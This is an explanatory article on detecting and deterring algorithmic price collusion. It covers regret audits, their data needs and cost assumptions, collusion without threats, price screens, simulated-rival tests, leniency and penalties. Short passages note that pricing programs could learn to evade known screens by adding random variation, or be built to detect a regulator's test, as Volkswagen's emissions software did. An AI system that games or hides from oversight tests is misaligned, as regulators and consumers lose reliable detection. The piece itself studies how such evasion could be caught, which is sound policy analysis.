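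4. The auditor adds a margin for error, which is larger when the record is less informative, and compares the result with a limit.

The original test requires the program to try every price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement by assuming the worst about prices the seller never tried. If the game company has never charged £9, the auditor assumes that it would have sold as many copies at that price as at £8, earning £90. This raises the company's regret from £30 to £40. A seller can avoid such assumptions by trying more prices.

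The verdict depends on what happened, regardless of what the owner planned. For example, if a seller flips a coin to decide whether to run a collusive program and the result is not to run it, the seller passes.

### How much data a verdict takes

Hartline and colleagues' 2024 paper gives a number of periods that is always enough for a verdict:

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kp/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

Here *k* is the number of possible prices, *p* is the highest price, α is the accepted chance of error, π is the smallest probability the program gives to any price, and *r* is the permitted regret per potential customer. A seller whose regret per potential customer is at most *r* will probably pass, and one whose regret is at least 2*r* will probably fail.

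Suppose the game company has 20 potential customers a day and ten possible prices, from £1 to £10. The auditor permits a regret of £10 a day, or 50p per potential customer, and accepts a 5% chance of error. If the program gives every price at least a 1% chance, the formula requires about 6.8 billion periods. Even a program that changed its price every second would take about 215 years. Raising the minimum chance to 5% cuts this to about 290 million periods, but the program would then choose half of its prices at random.

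The formula has to cover every possible market, so many real cases should need less data. But the error margin in step 4 comes from the same mathematics, so a seller with too short a record fails the audit even if it competes. The 2025 paper acknowledges that the audit suits online markets with very frequent sales. It would be useless for a landlord who lets 50 apartments a year.

### When the auditor has the wrong cost

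Regret depends on profit, so the auditor needs to know roughly what each sale costs the seller. The game company sells 5 copies a day at £10 and would sell 10 at £8. It pays nothing for each extra copy, but the auditor may not know whether it owes a royalty to the game's developer. Leaving other prices aside, the possible royalties give these results:

| Royalty per copy | Daily profit at £10 | Daily profit at £8 | Regret |
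|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £50 | £80 | £30 |
| £2 | £40 | £60 | £20 |
| £4 | £30 | £40 | £10 |
| £6 | £20 | £20 | £0 |

If the auditor considers royalties of up to £2, the lowest regret is £20 and the company should fail. If the auditor allows for £6, the lowest regret is zero and the company passes at the same price. But an honest company that really pays £6 would wrongly fail if the auditor ruled out anything above £2.

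Hartline and colleagues' 2025 paper shows that a seller charging above competitive prices can pass an audit even if no one lies about costs. Two simple Q-learning programs, with costs of 10p and 20p, set prices for a million rounds in each of 100 runs. They mostly settled on 60p and 65p, compared with competitive prices of 50p and 55p. The first seller's estimated regret was about 1.2p at its true cost of 10p, but 0.3p assuming a cost of 30p. With a limit of 0.6p, an auditor would catch the seller if they knew its true cost, but not if they thought 30p was possible.

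These figures are estimates without the full margin for error. Applied to this simulation, the formula would require more than 600 trillion rounds.

The researchers suggest that investigators narrow the range by studying the seller and its industry. That would bring back some of the slow, case-by-case work that the audit is meant to avoid. The model also treats a seller's cost as constant, so it doesn't suit a petrol station whose wholesale price changes every day.

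### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* is the strongest challenge to the idea that well-behaved programs lead to competitive prices. In its main model, the cheaper of two sellers gets every customer, and supplying the product costs nothing. If sellers can set any price from 1p to £1 in 1p steps, the competitive price is at most 2p and the monopoly price is £1.

One seller uses a learning program that has no external regret and possibly no calibrated regret. The other seller draws its price each day from fixed odds and never reacts to anything. With the best odds, it charges 99p on about 37% of days and lower prices, down to about 36p, on the rest. The learner then earns about 36p per customer at any price from 36p to 98p, because a higher price wins less often but earns more when it does. Making 99p slightly more likely makes 98p the learner's best choice.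 Customers pay about 73p on average, and each seller earns about half.

Neither program makes a threat. The first only looks for its most profitable price, and the second can't punish anyone because it ignores its rival. Neither seller could gain much by switching to a different program.

The audit would pass the learner if its calibrated regret had shrunk, but it would catch the other seller. That seller could have won every customer by charging 97p when its rival charged 98p, so its regret is about 61p per customer, and it would fail on external regret too. Hartline and colleagues make this reply in their 2025 paper, and add that prices can't stay high if both sellers have no calibrated regret.

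| Regret of the two programs | Where prices can end up |
|---|---|
| Neither has calibrated regret | At the competitive level |
| Neither has external regret | Above the competitive level in some cases |
| One has no calibrated regret, the other has a lot | At almost three-quarters of the monopoly price |

The middle row shows why the audit needs the stricter measure. The 2025 paper constructs a market in which one seller steers a common type of learner into high prices, though neither has external regret. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* reports that two learners of that type would reach competitive prices in the winner-takes-all market, so the danger comes from a rival that exploits how they learn.

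The reply doesn't fully answer the challenge. If the second seller had charged 97p every day, the learner would soon have moved to 96p, so the second seller could not have kept earning the profit that, according to the audit, it passed up. It would fail the audit even though it made no threat, joined no agreement and chose the most profitable program available. Calling its behaviour collusion stretches the meaning of the word, even though customers would benefit if the seller had to change that behaviour.

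### Why programs can't avoid giving information away

Another way to prevent collusion would be to forbid pricing programs from exchanging any useful information, even through their prices. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that this would rule out good learning programs.

The paper's argument starts with a program that chooses among three actions. In each of the first 500 rounds, A earns 50p and B loses £1. In each of the next 500, A loses £1 and B earns £1. C always earns nothing. No single action makes a profit over all 1,000 rounds. But a program without calibrated regret has to choose A at first and switch to B before its losses on A exceed its earlier gains, which earns it at least £250. Its choices therefore reveal valuable information about conditions. The paper proves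 that, for many common learning methods, in some games two programs learning from each other cannot avoid this.

The researchers built these games to prove the point, and ordinary markets may behave differently. The researchers also overstate what existing laws forbid. They say their result undermines measures including California's AB 325 and New York's rent law, but both laws concern shared software.

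### Price screens and simulated rivals

A price screen checks market data for patterns common in cartels. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes several that regulators or researchers already use. In electricity markets, screens flag unusually similar prices and generators that hold back capacity together. In public contracts, they flag bidders who seem to take turns winning, and screens trained on cartels in one country have worked in others.

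Screens are easy to run and need no help from the sellers, but they can't easily distinguish collusion from price changes that have a shared cause. When a new office block raised the two car parks' competitive price from £4 to £6, a screen for sudden price rises would have flagged both owners. The regret audit would have passed them, because £6 had become each owner's best reply to the other. A screen for sudden changes would also miss two programs that had kept prices high from their first day. Idowu and colleagues warn that programs could learn to avoid a known screen, for example by adding random variation to their prices.

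A regulator could instead run a seller's program against simulated rivals and see how it responds. The test requires a working copy of the program but no sales records, so the regulator could run it before anyone pays a high price. Hartline and colleagues (2024) object that a pricing program can receive far more combinations of inputs than anyone could test. A firm could also design its program to detect the test, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions software.

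Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results also suggest that a collusive program could look competitive against an unfamiliar simulated rival, and that a test for retaliation could misclassify a badly learned reaction as a threat.

More realistic tests may help. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, criticise earlier evaluations for training programs for a very long time and giving them identical settings. According to Hartline and colleagues' 2026 paper, Luo and colleagues found that programs can reach high prices much faster if they start with pricing rules learned beforehand. A test that starts every program from scratch could miss this.

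| Method | What it needs | What it can miss | Whom it can wrongly accuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret audit | One seller's prices, odds, sales and range of costs | High prices that a higher cost would explain | Sellers that price badly or have short records |
| Price screen | Prices or bids from across the market | Collusion without an unusual pattern | Sellers with the same costs or changes in demand |
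| Simulated rivals | A working copy of the program | Collusion that depends on the real rival | Programs that react oddly to unfamiliar prices |

Hartline and colleagues (2025) argue that a test can justifiably fail sellers for pricing badly, because good software is easy to get and a firm has no sensible reason to use a program that loses it money. This argument is weaker for a shop that deliberately keeps prices low. Charging too little also creates regret, meaning missed profit, so the shop could fail unless its costs might plausibly be low enough to explain its prices. An auditor could reduce this problem by checking whether the shop would have earned more at higher or lower prices.

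### Who would hold the records

The regret audit can work with one seller's record because rivals' prices matter only through their effect on that seller's sales. A regulator could therefore audit a firm without collecting its competitors' confidential data. But a seller can pass the audit while its customers overpay, as the learner charging 98p would, so a regulator would need to audit every large seller.

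Sellers who keep their own records could falsify them. The 2024 paper suggests using cryptography to prove that a program really drew its prices with the odds it reported. If nobody recorded the odds, an auditor could estimate them from recent prices, as long as the program changes slowly.

Other organisations already hold part of the data. An online marketplace knows every seller's prices and sales but usually not their costs. Germany's fuel price database contains prices but not how much each station sold. A pricing software company may have all three, including the cost each client entered, and the 2025 paper suggests requiring such companies to keep it. But a company like RealPage could itself be under suspicion, so a regulator couldn't simply rely on its records.

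Firms would also need a reason to take part. The 2026 paper proposes a safe harbour, or legal protection, for programs that pass. This protection would reward firms for keeping good records without treating every failure as proof of guilt. However, a firm that passed by appearing to have high costs would get it too.

### Rewards for reporting a cartel

Human cartels often collapse because one member confesses, and each member has to worry that another will report first. When the European Commission fined truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

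This works badly when programs learn to collude by themselves, because their owners may not know about it and, if there was no agreement, have no offence to confess. A Q-learning program can't report collusion either, because its table of profit estimates has no entry for it. Idowu and colleagues suggest rewarding separate monitoring programs for reporting suspicious behaviour. They warn that this could encourage false reports against competitors, or lead programs to take turns colluding and collecting the reward.

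Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) to adapt leniency so that it doesn't require a confession. An authority promises to make up the lost revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but only if rivals retaliate by cutting theirs. If one car park cut its price from £6 to £4.50 and its neighbour retaliated, the authority would compensate the first. Retaliation would no longer deter either owner, so in theory both would rush to cut prices and the authority would never have to pay.

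A neighbour that loses customers may cut its price simply to win them back, and the authority would have to distinguish this from punishment. The promise would also do little where prices are high without any threat of punishment.

### Penalties that a program can learn from

A fine deters a cartel only if the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain. Each car park gains £40 a day, or £14,600 a year, by colluding at £6 instead of competing at £4. If the chance of being caught is 20%, the fine for a year's collusion has to exceed £73,000.

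An owner can do this calculation, but a pricing program responds only to the profits it receives. Chica and colleagues (2024), whose experiment Idowu and colleagues describe, trained Q-learning programs to set prices for competing platforms and cut their reward whenever they charged more than the market average. As the penalty rose, collusion fell almost to zero. But a rule like this would also penalise a seller that charges more because its product is better or costs more to make.

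Punishing a program is also harder than punishing a person. In an Australian waste cartel case, the courts fined two companies and banned their former chief executives from managing companies for five years. A ban on a program means little if its owner can change it slightly and release it under a new name. Fining the firm avoids this problem because the firm remains the same when its software changes. A fine may still seem unfair if the firm didn't know its program had learned to collude, but with regular audits, a firm that had already failed one could no longer say it didn't know.
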